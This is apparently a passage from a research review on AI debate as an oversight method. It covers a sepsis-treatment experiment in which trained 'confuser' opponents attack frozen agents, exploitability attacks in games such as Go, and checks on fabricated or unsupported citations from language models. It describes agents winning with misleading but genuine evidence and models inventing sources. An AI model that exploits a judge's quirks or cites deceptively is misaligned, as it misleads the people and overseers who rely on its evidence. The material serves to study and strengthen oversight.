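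These figures are accuracies, but they also limit the possible survival rates. Suppose the judge accepted the isolated agent's claims in 90 of 100 cases before the reply and in 38 of the same 100 after it. Then at most 38 of the 90 accepted claims survived, or 42%. At least 28 survived, or 31%, because at most ten of the 38 could have come from cases the judge had first rejected. The same calculation gives the debate-trained agents a survival rate between 83% and 94%. These ranges are approximate because the agent chose all six measurements in the first condition and only three in the second.

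The pattern held with only four measurements. The judge was right about 59% of the time when they were chosen at random and almost 90% of the time when any of the agents chose them. The confusers had a similar effect to before.

Sukovic and Radanovic also tried rewarding the debate agents for the size of their lead in the judge's scores, whereas the original game counts only who won. They expected that this might give the agents more information to learn from. The change made little difference without a confuser, and the agents did slightly worse against one. This may be because rewarding large leads encourages evidence that usually wins by a lot but sometimes loses, like P in the earlier example with four pieces of evidence.

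### Why the isolated agent did so badly

The natural explanation is that the isolated agent had never met an opponent. However, it also differed from the debate agents in other ways.

The 38% comes from the "precommit" version, in which the isolated agent reveals its three measurements before the confuser reveals three. The debate agents take turns with their confusers, so they can react to measurements already revealed. The precommit agent also learned from a different judge, trained to score three measurements at a time, whereas the final verdict depends on six.

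A second version, called "adaptive", removes these differences but introduces another. The isolated agent learns to choose all six measurements for the usual judge and then has to take turns with a confuser. This agent did even worse than the one in the precommit version. Sukovic and Radanovic attribute this to the unfamiliar format. An agent trained to choose six measurements may start with some that only make sense together with the rest, but it gets to choose only three.

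The rewards also differ. The isolated agent learned to raise the score of the clinician's treatment, while the debate agents learned to get that score above the rival treatment's. A measurement showing that the patient is very ill might raise the scores of several strong treatments, which would help the isolated agent in training but not help it much in a debate.

Kovařík and Carey's model suggests that practice against an opponent should help when measurements change one another's meaning, as when a lack of fluid explains low blood pressure. If every measurement is instead independent evidence, each has a fixed weight, and the judge in effect adds up the weights. The best three measurements for a treatment are then the same whatever the other side reveals, so an agent that had always worked alone would choose just as well as one trained in debate. Measurements may often change one another's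 meaning in the sepsis records, or the differences in format and reward may account for much of the gap.

Training one more agent against an opponent that reveals measurements at random could help to settle this. The agent would take turns, face the usual judge and earn the same reward as the debate agents. If its accuracy also fell to around 38% against a confuser, the debate agents' advantage would have to come from facing an opponent that was trying to win. If its accuracy stayed at 85%, the advantage would come from the format or the reward.

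### What a failed attack shows

Freezing an agent and training an opponent against it is an established test in games research. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) presents a general version. A player's exploitability is, roughly, how much the best possible opponent could gain against it. Nobody can compute this in large games. But a frozen player is just part of its opponent's environment, so the opponent faces an ordinary learning problem, and a network can learn to exploit the frozen player.

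Training a separate confuser for each agent was a sensible choice, because a generally strong player is not a good substitute for a specialist. In rock-paper-scissors, playing at random is theoretically optimal, but it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Timbers and colleagues found something similar in a small poker game, where a nearly perfect player won only 30% of what it could have won from a weak opponent.

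The attacker may miss the best attack, so its success sets a minimum for how vulnerable the frozen player is. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes its result from this test as a lower-bound estimate, and *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which trained attackers against an agent that plays Liar's Poker, notes that an optimal attacker might find better exploits. For the sepsis agents, the 85% result is therefore less secure than the 38% result, because it comes from attacks that mostly failed and a better confuser might succeed. The attack behind the 38% already succeeded, so a better confuser could only push that figure lower.

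How much an attacker misses depends on the game. In two games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, the neural-network attackers that Timbers and colleagues trained found between 86% and 97% of it. For chess, they trained a program in the style of AlphaZero and attacked versions saved at different stages of its training. The attacker beat an early version but found nothing against later ones, even though the program lost to the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed against these versions because it never won a game, and so had no signal to learn from.

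In Go, however, the attacker beat a strong program almost every time. It steered the game to a position where the program was confident of winning and passed. This ended the game, and the program lost under the computer's scoring rules, though human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded it the win. The attacker had found an error in how the program evaluated an unusual position, without playing better Go in the ordinary sense.

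In the sepsis experiment, a confuser may rarely win against a debate-trained agent and so get few rewards to learn from, like the attacker in chess. If it does succeed, it may have found measurements that a doctor would recognise as good reasons for the other treatment, or combinations that the small judge network scores wrongly. The judge learned from random sets of measurements, and the confuser is free to look for unusual ones. Judge accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

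The confusers may also have been weaker than the opponents the debate agents faced in training. Their layers had 256 units, compared with 512 for the agents. The standard training run for an arguing agent was one million steps, whereas the maxmin agent's training opponent had a total of fifty million. If the confusers had the standard run, the maxmin agent faced an easier opponent in the test than in training. A simple check would be to use the old training opponent as a confuser too, and report the worse result.

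It would also help to know how accuracy changes as a confuser gets more training. Timbers and colleagues recommend looking at how hard an exploit is to learn, since an agent that loses to one very clever line of play is better than one that always loses. In their Go experiment, the attacker needed much longer to learn an exploit when the program had more time to search. For the sepsis agents, accuracy that levelled off at 85% would be much more reassuring than accuracy that was still falling when the confuser's training stopped.

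Such attacks can require a lot of computation. The Diplomacy researchers found that training an attacker against their full system would take too much, so they trained one against a network that imitated the system and needed less computation. They thought the imitation was almost certainly easier to exploit than the original. Anyone testing a large language model this way may also have to choose between attacking the full model and attacking an imitation.

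### Accurate evidence for one side

Both sides could only reveal accurate entries from the record, so the confuser test does not show how the agents would perform if an opponent disputed the accuracy of a reading. Sukovic and Radanovic acknowledge that the available arguments are difficult to define outside a setting like this one. They suggest using sentences, paragraphs or references as evidence when working with text, and earlier cases when an agent makes a series of decisions.

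Three measurements per side may also be too few. Kovařík and Carey prove that, in their model, debate finds the truth if each side can reveal as many facts as the answer depends on, because either side can then show the judge everything relevant. With one turn too few, the debate can fail completely. Suppose a treatment is right only if four conditions hold. Its defender can show three, and if the opponent doesn't mention the fourth, the judge may reject the right treatment even though nobody has said anything against it.

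Another limitation is that the agents in the confuser test always defended the clinician's treatment. This was also their role in training, since Sukovic and Radanovic had the first player in each debate argue for the preferred option. If the same agents could also hold off a confuser 85% of the time when defending the random treatment, surviving refutation would reflect the agents' skill and give no information about which treatment the clinician chose.

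The experiment offers some evidence against this possibility. In the comparison with SHAP, debate-trained networks argued both sides, and the judge still chose the clinician's treatment more often than SHAP's 70%. So the clinician's treatment seems to have an advantage when both sides are debate-trained. But the isolated agent's result shows that the random treatment can win most of the time if it has the better advocate. A direct test would assign each frozen agent a treatment by coin toss, train a new confuser for each role, and compare the results. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* recommends the same kind of comparison for true and false answers.

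### What "human preferences" means here

In their abstract, Sukovic and Radanovic describe the evidence from debate-trained agents as "resilient to refutations" and closely aligned with human preferences. They only assumed that humans prefer the clinician's treatment to a random alternative. No doctor or patient looked at the six measurements, compared two sets of evidence, or said whether an argument was convincing.

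The random alternative also makes the comparison easier than most real disagreements. Depending on what the clinician chose, three to eight of the twenty-four alternatives are within one dose level of that choice for both drugs. At least two-thirds are further away, such as no vasopressors when the doctor gave a high dose. Doctors who disagree about a patient are more likely to be choosing between neighbouring doses. The researchers built a second set of preferences from neighbouring treatments and trained a judge on it. They also tried other versions, including one that paired the clinician's treatment with all twenty-four alternatives, but the version with neighbouring treatments was the hardest.

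Evidence can also predict a doctor's choice without justifying it. The record includes the total fluid given so far, and doctors may tend to continue what they have started. If so, this number would help the judge guess the next dose, and an agent would learn to reveal it. But having already given a lot of fluid is hardly a reason to give more. High judge accuracy therefore shows that the evidence predicts what the doctor did, but not that it contains the reasons a doctor would give.

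The experiment also does not show that the clinician's treatment was the best one, since the records cover only the treatment each patient received. Sukovic and Radanovic mention that preferences from several people would vary more than the single preference they assumed. They also warn that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already find its conclusion plausible, particularly when short of time.

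### Rewarding a treatment policy for winning debates

The main purpose of the debate was to train a system that chooses treatments, which researchers call a policy. Sukovic and Radanovic first trained a baseline policy on clinical rewards alone. It received 15 points if the patient survived, lost 15 if the patient died, and had smaller adjustments along the way for organ failure and blood lactate. They then trained further policies with the reward

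(1 − λ) × clinical reward + λ × debate reward.

The debate reward is +5 if the judge prefers the treatment to the baseline policy's choice, −5 if it prefers the baseline's choice, and 0 if it scores them equally. The weight λ ranges from 0, which gives the baseline policy, to 1, which removes the clinical reward.

As λ increased, the policies chose the same treatment as the baseline less often: 49% of the time at λ = 0.25, 40% at 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 35% at 1. Where they differed, the judge increasingly preferred the debate-trained policy. Clinical performance suffered somewhat, but even the policy trained only on debate rewards remained competitive. That may be because the judge had learned to favour clinicians' choices. A policy trained to win its preference will tend to imitate clinicians, and about 94% of their patients survived.

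The researchers also trained policies with a judge that could see all forty-four measurements. They counted a policy as aligned in a case if it valued the clinician's treatment at least as highly as the random alternative. By this standard, policies trained with six measurements selected by debate did about as well as those trained with the full record. The full-record policies performed better clinically, and their advantage seemed to grow as λ increased. Debate therefore preserved most of the information the judge needed but apparently left out some that mattered for the patients.

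All these clinical results are estimates from old records, since none of the policies was used to treat patients. The researchers gave more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembled what the new policy would have recommended, which required another network to estimate how likely a clinician was to choose each treatment. They also found that mortality was lowest where the recorded doses were close to the policy's recommendations, and took this as a sign that the policies might be valid. But patients who received unusual doses may already have been sicker. Any policy that recommended ordinary doses could then show the same pattern, whether or not following it would save lives.

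## Checking quotations and cited sources

In the sepsis game, neither side could invent evidence, because every measurement came from the patient's record. An agent that argues in text, however, can make up a quotation or a source. Suppose it recommends the high dose of vasopressors and cites a clinical guideline. The guideline may not exist, or it may not contain that recommendation. It may also recommend high doses but, in the next sentence, exclude patients who have had hardly any fluid. A checker therefore has to determine whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the agent left out anything that would change the verdict.

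*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, makes a similar distinction between whether a source exists and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. It notes that a chatbot's citations often establish only that a source exists, and sometimes not even that. Whether the source is adequate depends on things like the study's design, its date and the patients it covered.

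### Does the source exist?

Language models can cite papers that don't exist, in correctly formatted references with real researchers' names and plausible dates. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, cites earlier estimates that 30% to 69% of model-generated biomedical references are fabricated. The audit also found fabricated references in peer-reviewed papers, at an accelerating rate. An assistant that searches the web before it answers should fabricate fewer references, because it can link to pages it has retrieved.

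To check a reference, a person or program looks for it in scholarly databases and on the web. Nature's news team worked with Grounded AI, a company whose software does this, to estimate how many invented references reach print. The company's chief executive calls some of them "Frankenstein" citations, which look real but don't refer to any real work. Human authors also get titles and years wrong, so a failed search doesn't prove that a model invented the reference. A strict program will flag these ordinary mistakes, but loosening it will let some Frankenstein citations through.

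A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the exact text. Michael and colleagues similarly highlighted verbatim quotations. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this check that Kenton and others developed for debates in 2024. The debaters argued about whether a language model's response contained an error, and quoted the requirements that the response had to meet. The program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly and unverified otherwise. The judge's instructions warned against trusting unverified quotations, including any that a debater had put in ordinary quotation marks.

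String matching takes little compute and requires no judgment, but a changed hyphen can make a genuine quotation fail, and a quotation of one or two words will match almost any long text. It also doesn't test whether a debater has understood the words. Chen and colleagues use "fake evidence" to describe a debater misinterpreting the requirements of the task in their competitive debates, which a debater can do even while quoting those requirements exactly.

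### Does it support the claim?

The next check is whether someone who accepts the source should also accept the claim. Researchers call this relation entailment, and either people or a language model can judge it. It needs to be recorded separately from whether the source exists, because a program that tests only for existence would pass a genuine paper that never mentions the point in question. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers sorted every citation into four groups, according to whether the source was genuine and whether it contained the cited information.

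Debate experiments include this check to varying degrees. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4o argued for and against statements about COVID-19. The debaters tagged their evidence and linked to each source. The researchers supplied the sources and included misinformation so that the side defending a false statement also had something to cite.

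In one version of the instructions, AI judges were told to treat evidence as verified if both the tagged words and a link were present. This test is much weaker than string matching, because the tagged words might not appear on the linked page. GPT-4o had expanded the search-result snippets to give the debaters more material, although the researchers took care to keep the expanded text accurate. Debate still improved people's judgments, perhaps partly because an opponent could object to a misused source.

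*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system that gives the judge more to check. It follows the rules of American school and college policy debate, in which evidence comes on "cards". Each card contains a verbatim quotation, often several pages long, with the key words highlighted, a full citation, and a "tag" that briefly states what the quotation is meant to show. DeepDebater searches more than three million cards from real tournaments, chooses one and rewrites the tag. Since people made the cards, the system has little opportunity to invent a quotation, and anyone can compare the tag with the text below it.

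Five experienced debate coaches rated three of the system's arguments and three written by people. For how faithfully the tags summarised the cards, they gave the system 4.81 out of 5 and the people 4.05. But at least one tag overstates its source in the system's published sample debate, which is about whether the United States, Canada and Mexico should form a union like the European Union. The card quotes an article by Marina Caparini on transnational organised crime, which according to the tag "directly proves the necessity" of the union. Caparini writes that fighting such crime demands international cooperation. Countries can cooperate in many ways without forming a union. A string match would not catch the overstatement, because the quotation itself is genuine.

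### How often citations lack support

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, which generates medical questions, puts them to language models and tests whether the cited sources support the answers. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers, since random scattering would put at least one in almost every answer of ten statements.

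A language model judged whether the cited sources supported the claims, and doctors' independent assessments agreed with the results. In an earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time about whether a source was relevant.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search and research systems in August 2025. Each system received 303 questions, 168 about contentious issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model split each answer into statements and marked the ones relevant to the question. A program downloaded the listed sources, and the model then decided whether each source supported each statement, which took about 80,000 decisions.

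The table gives results for the five research modes and for GPT-5's ordinary web search, including two kinds of failure. A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it. A citation is inaccurate if the source it points to doesn't support the statement, even if another listed source does.

| System | Sources per answer | Relevant statements without support | Accurate citations |
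|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The paper lists the share of Gemini's citations that were accurate as 40.3% in its text but 50.3% in its table. Between 23% and 47% of relevant statements lacked support in the ordinary search modes of You.com and Perplexity, and both did worse on this measure in the modes meant for more thorough research.

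These rates depend heavily on the model that judged support. On 100 pairs that people also labelled, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs, which would mean agreement on about 81% of pairs if both had labelled half of them "supported". The errors probably make the systems look worse than they were. You.com listed 57 sources per answer, so if the model had wrongly accepted even 5% of pairs at random, it would have credited over 90% of unsupported statements with at least one supporting source. It found no supporting source for three-quarters of the relevant statements, so wrong acceptances must have been rare, and most of the disagreements with people may have been wrong rejections. The program also couldn't open about 15% of the links, so statements that relied on those pages could count as unsupported.

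Perplexity's 97.5% is particularly hard to interpret because more than half of its citations were accurate. Both figures can be right only if the accurate citations were concentrated in a few answers or mostly belonged to statements that the model classified as irrelevant. The companies have also updated their products since August 2025.

A statement may be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, and an unreliable source may support a false one. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore splits answers into small units, compares each with the cited evidence, and records whether the support comes from a credible source. Without the credibility check, an assistant could get a perfect score by accurately citing a website that spreads misinformation.

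### What the quotation leaves out

An accurate quotation can support a claim that the next sentence in the source undermines. Suppose an agent claims that checking quotations is a major reason a certain kind of AI debate works well. It cites Chen and colleagues, who designed a debate with three features: a program checks quotations, debaters state their confidence, and each debater names a possible flaw in their own argument. After removing these features in turn, the researchers write that "each component contributes to the final performance". The quotation is exact, and it supports the agent's claim because the quotation check is one of the components.

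In the next sentence, however, they report that the debate still far outperforms its rivals without any of the three features. They conclude that "the core advantage comes from the collaborative game structure", meaning that the debaters' instructions ask them to find the truth together instead of trying to win. This makes the agent's claim look wrong, and the detailed results are further evidence against it. On a 100-point scale that mainly rewards finding errors, the average score was 86.20 with the quotation check and 86.15 without it. On one of the three tasks, removing the check raised the score.

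Reading further in the paper also weakens the second sentence. Its comparison gives competitive debate a score of 57, but in the paper's main results, competitive debate scores 80 with the same two models and the same judge. Against that score, collaborative debate without its three features leads by about five points instead of twenty-eight. Missing context can therefore be anywhere in a document, and it may count against either side.

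A checker can look for omissions systematically by reading the sentences around a quotation, then searching the rest of the source and other sources for passages that count against the claim. The judge sees the original evidence first and these passages afterwards, and the omission mattered if the verdict changes. The confuser did the checker's job in the sepsis experiment, but it had only forty-four measurements to choose from.

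A text search can easily miss the decisive passage. A keyword search for "quotation" would not find Chen and colleagues' second sentence, because it doesn't contain the word. An empty result therefore doesn't show that there is nothing to find. A very thorough search can return too many passages, since almost every source contains qualifications, and a judge who has to read them all may overlook the important one.

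DeepDebater finds its cards by keyword, and its collection ends in 2022, so its instructions tell the agents to argue as if it were still that year. Roush and colleagues warn that retrieval errors and cherry-picking can produce "factually referenced but misleading" claims, and that their system isn't guaranteed to select the strongest or most recent evidence. Because the agents are trying to win, they may also prefer arguments that are "strategically potent but epistemically fragile", such as those that depend on an unlikely catastrophe. The system won 85% of twenty simulated debates against cases written by people, with a language model as judge. This win rate reflects the potency of its arguments and doesn't show whether they are fragile.

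Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured one-sidedness, which is close to omission. Their questions on contentious issues lean towards one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. By this standard, between 55% and 95% of the research modes' answers were one-sided. The measure is crude, because a single token concession is enough for an answer to count as balanced, and on some questions a one-sided answer may be correct.

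They also gave GPT-5's research mode opposite versions of the same question, and it produced a one-sided answer to each. It could evidently find the opposing arguments, since it used them when the question was reversed. An evaluator could ask both versions of every question, then show the judge one answer's evidence followed by the other's. If the judge's verdict changes, the first answer left out something important.

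## Whether the evidence matches what people prefer

Evidence can be genuine and complete and still not be what people want. In the hospital case, "matches human preferences" could mean that the agent's three measurements lead a judge to the treatment doctors prefer. Researchers can test this without showing doctors the agent's evidence. They need doctors' choices between treatments, based on the whole record, and a judge's verdicts on the same patients, based only on the selected measurements. Sukovic and Radanovic tested this kind of match, using the clinician's recorded treatment as the doctors' choice.

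Matching human preferences could also mean that doctors would choose the same evidence. An agent might lead the judge to the right treatment by showing the patient's age and weight, when any doctor would have pointed to the blood pressure. To test this, researchers need doctors to select measurements themselves or to compare two sets of measurements. Both sets should support the same treatment, because otherwise doctors may pick the set whose conclusion they like.

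For text evidence, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) shows a language model two paragraphs that answer a controversial question in opposite ways, in both orders, and records how often the model chooses each paragraph's answer. Researchers could show people the same pairs and check whether they most often choose the answers from the same paragraphs.

Finally, it could mean that doctors find the evidence convincing both before and after hearing the reply. Testing this requires asking each doctor before and after the reply, or asking two similar groups, only one of which hears it. Using two groups avoids the problem that people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it.

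### Turning choices into a judge

Preference data usually consist of choices between two options. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into scores. It uses the same formula as the sepsis judge, which divides the exponential of one option's score by the sum of both exponentials. For scores of 1.2 and 0.2, this gives

exp 1.2 / (exp 1.2 + exp 0.2) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22) = 0.73.

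The model therefore predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first option. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same prediction.

To fit the model, a program adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives the first option a 73% probability, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose that option and 1.31 if they chose the second. If 73 of 100 people chose the first option, the total penalty is lowest when its score is about one point higher than the second's. Because the sepsis judge calculates its scores from the treatment and the evidence, it can also score cases that no person has seen.

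Giving each option a single score assumes that people's preferences form a consistent order. If a leads b by one point and b leads c by one point, the model has to predict that 88% of people prefer a to c. If most people prefer c to a, no set of scores will fit all three comparisons.

A prediction of 73% also leaves the source of the uncertainty unclear. Perhaps 73% of people firmly prefer the first option, or perhaps everyone is unsure. The sepsis judge was trained on one clinician's choice per case, so its 73% reflects how well six measurements predict that choice, not how many doctors would agree.

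### How much agreement is possible

If 73% of people prefer the first option, a model that always predicts the first option will match a randomly chosen person 73% of the time. No model can do better without knowing something about that person. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another, even if its judgment is no better than theirs.

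People are nearly unanimous on some pairs and divided on others, so one has to estimate the limit. If two randomly chosen people agree on a share A of the pairs, the best possible agreement with one person lies between A and

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The upper value applies if people split in the same proportions on every pair, and the lower value if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

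To report agreement against this limit, researchers need at least two people to judge the same pairs. They can then report how often people agree with each other, how often the model agrees with individual people, and how much agreement guessing would produce. If guessing gives 50% and the limit is 73%, a model that scores 62% has made about half of the possible improvement over guessing. Agreement with a majority vote needs a separate figure, since a model could reach 100% on that measure even where people are divided. Separate results for nearly unanimous pairs also help, because disagreement between people can explain few of the model's errors on them.

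Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which should have a citation. People most often wanted citations for medical claims, which they chose over vaguely worded sentences 76% of the time. Of the eleven language models that answered the same question, the best agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs. Ando and Harada conclude that current models only weakly predict human preferences. However, only one person judged each of the 2,596 pairs, so they could not calculate how much disagreement among people limits a model's score, and some of the shortfall may be due to that disagreement.

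The training results suggest that the models could match human choices more closely. After training on about half of the human choices, Mistral Large agreed with people 9.7% more often on the other half. If its original score on that half was close to its overall score of 60%, this would bring it to about 65%. However, the same training slightly reduced Llama 70B's agreement with people.

### Sentences chosen to convince a machine

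Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of whether evidence selected to convince a model also convinces people, in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*. They used two sets of English reading-comprehension exams for Chinese students: RACE, which has written passages and four possible answers per question, and DREAM, which has dialogues and three. Teachers had designed the wrong answers to be plausible, so an agent could often find some support for them.

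The researchers trained models to answer the questions, then assigned each possible answer to an agent. The agent selected the sentence from the passage that most increased a model's confidence in that answer. Some agents tested every sentence on the model, while others learned to predict each sentence's effect instead. The models included BERT, a neural network for processing language, and simpler programs that compared words.

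For 100 questions from each exam, people recruited online saw the question, the possible answers and one selected sentence, but not the passage. On RACE, they chose the agent's answer 42.0% of the time when the best agent had selected the sentence, compared with 41.6% when other people had selected it and 25% with no sentence. On DREAM, the figures were 52.3%, 50.7% and 33.3%. The best agents were therefore about as convincing as people, though they may have selected different sentences.

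In another test, people saw the sentences for all the possible answers together. This is the study's closest test of whether evidence still convinces people after a reply. The table shows how often they chose a right answer and, in the last column, how often on average they chose each wrong one. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Exam and agent | Type of answer | No sentence | Only this answer's sentence | Sentences for all answers |
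|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, agent that predicts BERT | Right | 52.5% | 74.6% | 71.6% |
| RACE, agent that predicts BERT | Wrong | 15.8% | 31.1% | 9.5% |
| DREAM, agent that searches with BERT | Right | 43.3% | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| DREAM, agent that searches with BERT | Wrong | 28.4% | 34.6% | 8.1% |

On RACE, a single sentence nearly doubled the appeal of a wrong answer, but the effect disappeared when people could also read the sentences for the other answers. Support for right answers barely changed. These are comparisons between conditions, so they don't show how many individuals changed their minds. The competing sentences were chosen to support their own answers, so a refuter trying to discredit a particular sentence might have found a more damaging one.

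Evidence that convinced a model did not always convince people. On DREAM, when an agent used a word-comparison program called fastText to select sentences for wrong answers, people chose those answers 24.5% of the time, less often than with no sentence. On RACE, sentences selected by a direct search for what convinced BERT persuaded people 38.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the agent trained to predict BERT's responses. Perez and colleagues suggest that a direct search can find sentences that exploit the model's quirks, which are hard for a learning agent to predict.

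In one example, agents found sentences that led a model to answer that the Yueyang Tower in China was once named the Xianmei Tower or the Sanzui Tower. The sentences supported neither answer, and the tower's former name was actually the South Tower.

### Law graduates and language-model judges

Many legal disputes have no agreed answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used fifteen appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty versions of language models acted as judges, each reading one argument per side and deciding the case. All twenty favoured some of the models writing arguments over others. Arguments by GPT-5.1 were generally the most successful and those by GPT-4o the least.

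To find out whether people had the same preferences, the researchers gave two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. The table shows how often each graduate chose each model's arguments.

| Author of the argument | First graduate | Second graduate |
|---|---|---|
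| GPT-5.1 | 65.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 47.8% |

The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, or 56%. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.116, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If other law graduates would disagree as often, the formula above implies that even an ideal model would match one graduate's choices only 56% to 67% of the time. With so few pairs, the true agreement rate could even be 50%, which would mean there is no shared preference for a model to match.

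Still, both graduates preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the judge models did. If each had picked a favourite advocate at random, the chance of both picking GPT-5.1 would have been one in sixteen. People can disagree about most individual arguments and still notice that one advocate is better on average.

Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last, which Suttle and Lillis take as a sign that the judge models respond to features the graduates did not find important. One such feature may be the type of argument, since the judge models tended to favour arguments based mainly on the wording of the law over those based mainly on its purpose. Purpose was the main argument in 66% of GPT-4o's submissions and 36% of GPT-5.1's. However, an advocate may turn to the law's purpose because its wording favours the other side, so the type of argument may not explain the difference in rankings.

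The evidence for a mismatch is also fairly weak. Each author appeared in only 90 pairs, so each win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The tasks differed too, since the graduates compared arguments for the same side while the models decided between opposing sides. A fairer test would give the models the same 180 pairs and the same question as the graduates.

### Whether people prefer more citations

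Ordinary users must quickly judge whether an answer is well supported, and they can easily see how many citations it has. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a website where people asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and voted for the answer they preferred. Over seven weeks in 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and about 12,000 votes.

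The study added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model to see which ones were associated with winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which means an answer one unit higher on the study's normalised scale has a 55% chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched answer. The corresponding figure for length was 58%.

For about 800 conversations, a language model was given the cited pages and classified each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, each of which corresponds to about a 57% chance that users prefer the response. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and may be influenced simply by seeing a citation.

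The results are correlations, and answers with many citations may also be longer or cover more of the question. The language model's labelling mistakes could also make the two coefficients look more alike, because a supporting citation labelled irrelevant would count towards the wrong coefficient. A more direct test would randomly attach supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none to the same answer and compare the votes.

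The votes are noisy. In a check of 100 votes, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties. If experts and users were interchangeable, the best possible agreement with a single user would be between 68% and 80%. This assumption doesn't quite hold, because the user knows what they meant by the question.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found a different pattern in 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. The analysis controlled for the answers' length and how much of their content was unique. It also separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. Four citations to four different papers are as diverse as eight citations, two to each of those papers.

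A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. A much smaller set of 169 comparisons by other researchers showed the same pattern. Those researchers also tended to reject answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

These findings conflict with *Search Arena* less than they seem to, because *Search Arena* counted cited sources without holding diversity fixed, and citing a new source usually increases both diversity and the number of citations. The researchers disliked high counts partly because they disliked repeated citations to the same papers. They may also have been more likely than ordinary users to know the literature. But Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the claims, so their study doesn't show that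 researchers notice irrelevant citations.

Four language models also judged the same answers. They favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points per standard deviation. The models had no access to the cited sources, so they must have been responding to how the citations looked in the text. They also differed on the number of citations. For Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge answers, more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points, while two of the other models showed no significant preference.

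### When a preference can be wrong

Some of these preferences seem mistaken but make sense given what the user wanted. In *Search Arena*, for example, citing Wikipedia slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning. Miroyan and colleagues found a rejected answer that cited Wikipedia for a question about sports news, while the preferred answer cited a news outlet with more recent information. An evaluator who adjusted for the dislike of Wikipedia would have made the assistant worse. The researchers therefore treat a vote as a record of what the user preferred, not as proof that the answer was correct.

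The same defence doesn't work for irrelevant citations. Someone who prefers an answer because it cites a source presumably believes that the source supports it, and could often be mistaken. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6% of the citations it examined in AI search answers distorted their sources, and that 27.1% were to sources inappropriate for the subject. A reader who checks an inappropriate source may find that it says exactly what the answer claims, and still not realise that it is unsuitable.

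Preferences can be faulty even when there is no correct answer to compare them with. Suttle and Lillis argue that a legal judge should be open to persuasion but shouldn't decide a case on the advocates' skill. A judge who sides with whichever party has the more fluent advocate has decided for a bad reason, even if the law would permit either outcome.

People should decide for themselves what they want from an answer and how to weigh one consideration against another. But whether a source supports a claim is a question of fact, and their votes are only fallible evidence of it. An evaluator can tell people what a citation check found, show them the strongest counterargument, and let them vote again. If they change their vote, the first one was a mistake by their own standards. If they keep it, the evaluator has no good reason to overrule them just because an expert would have chosen differently.

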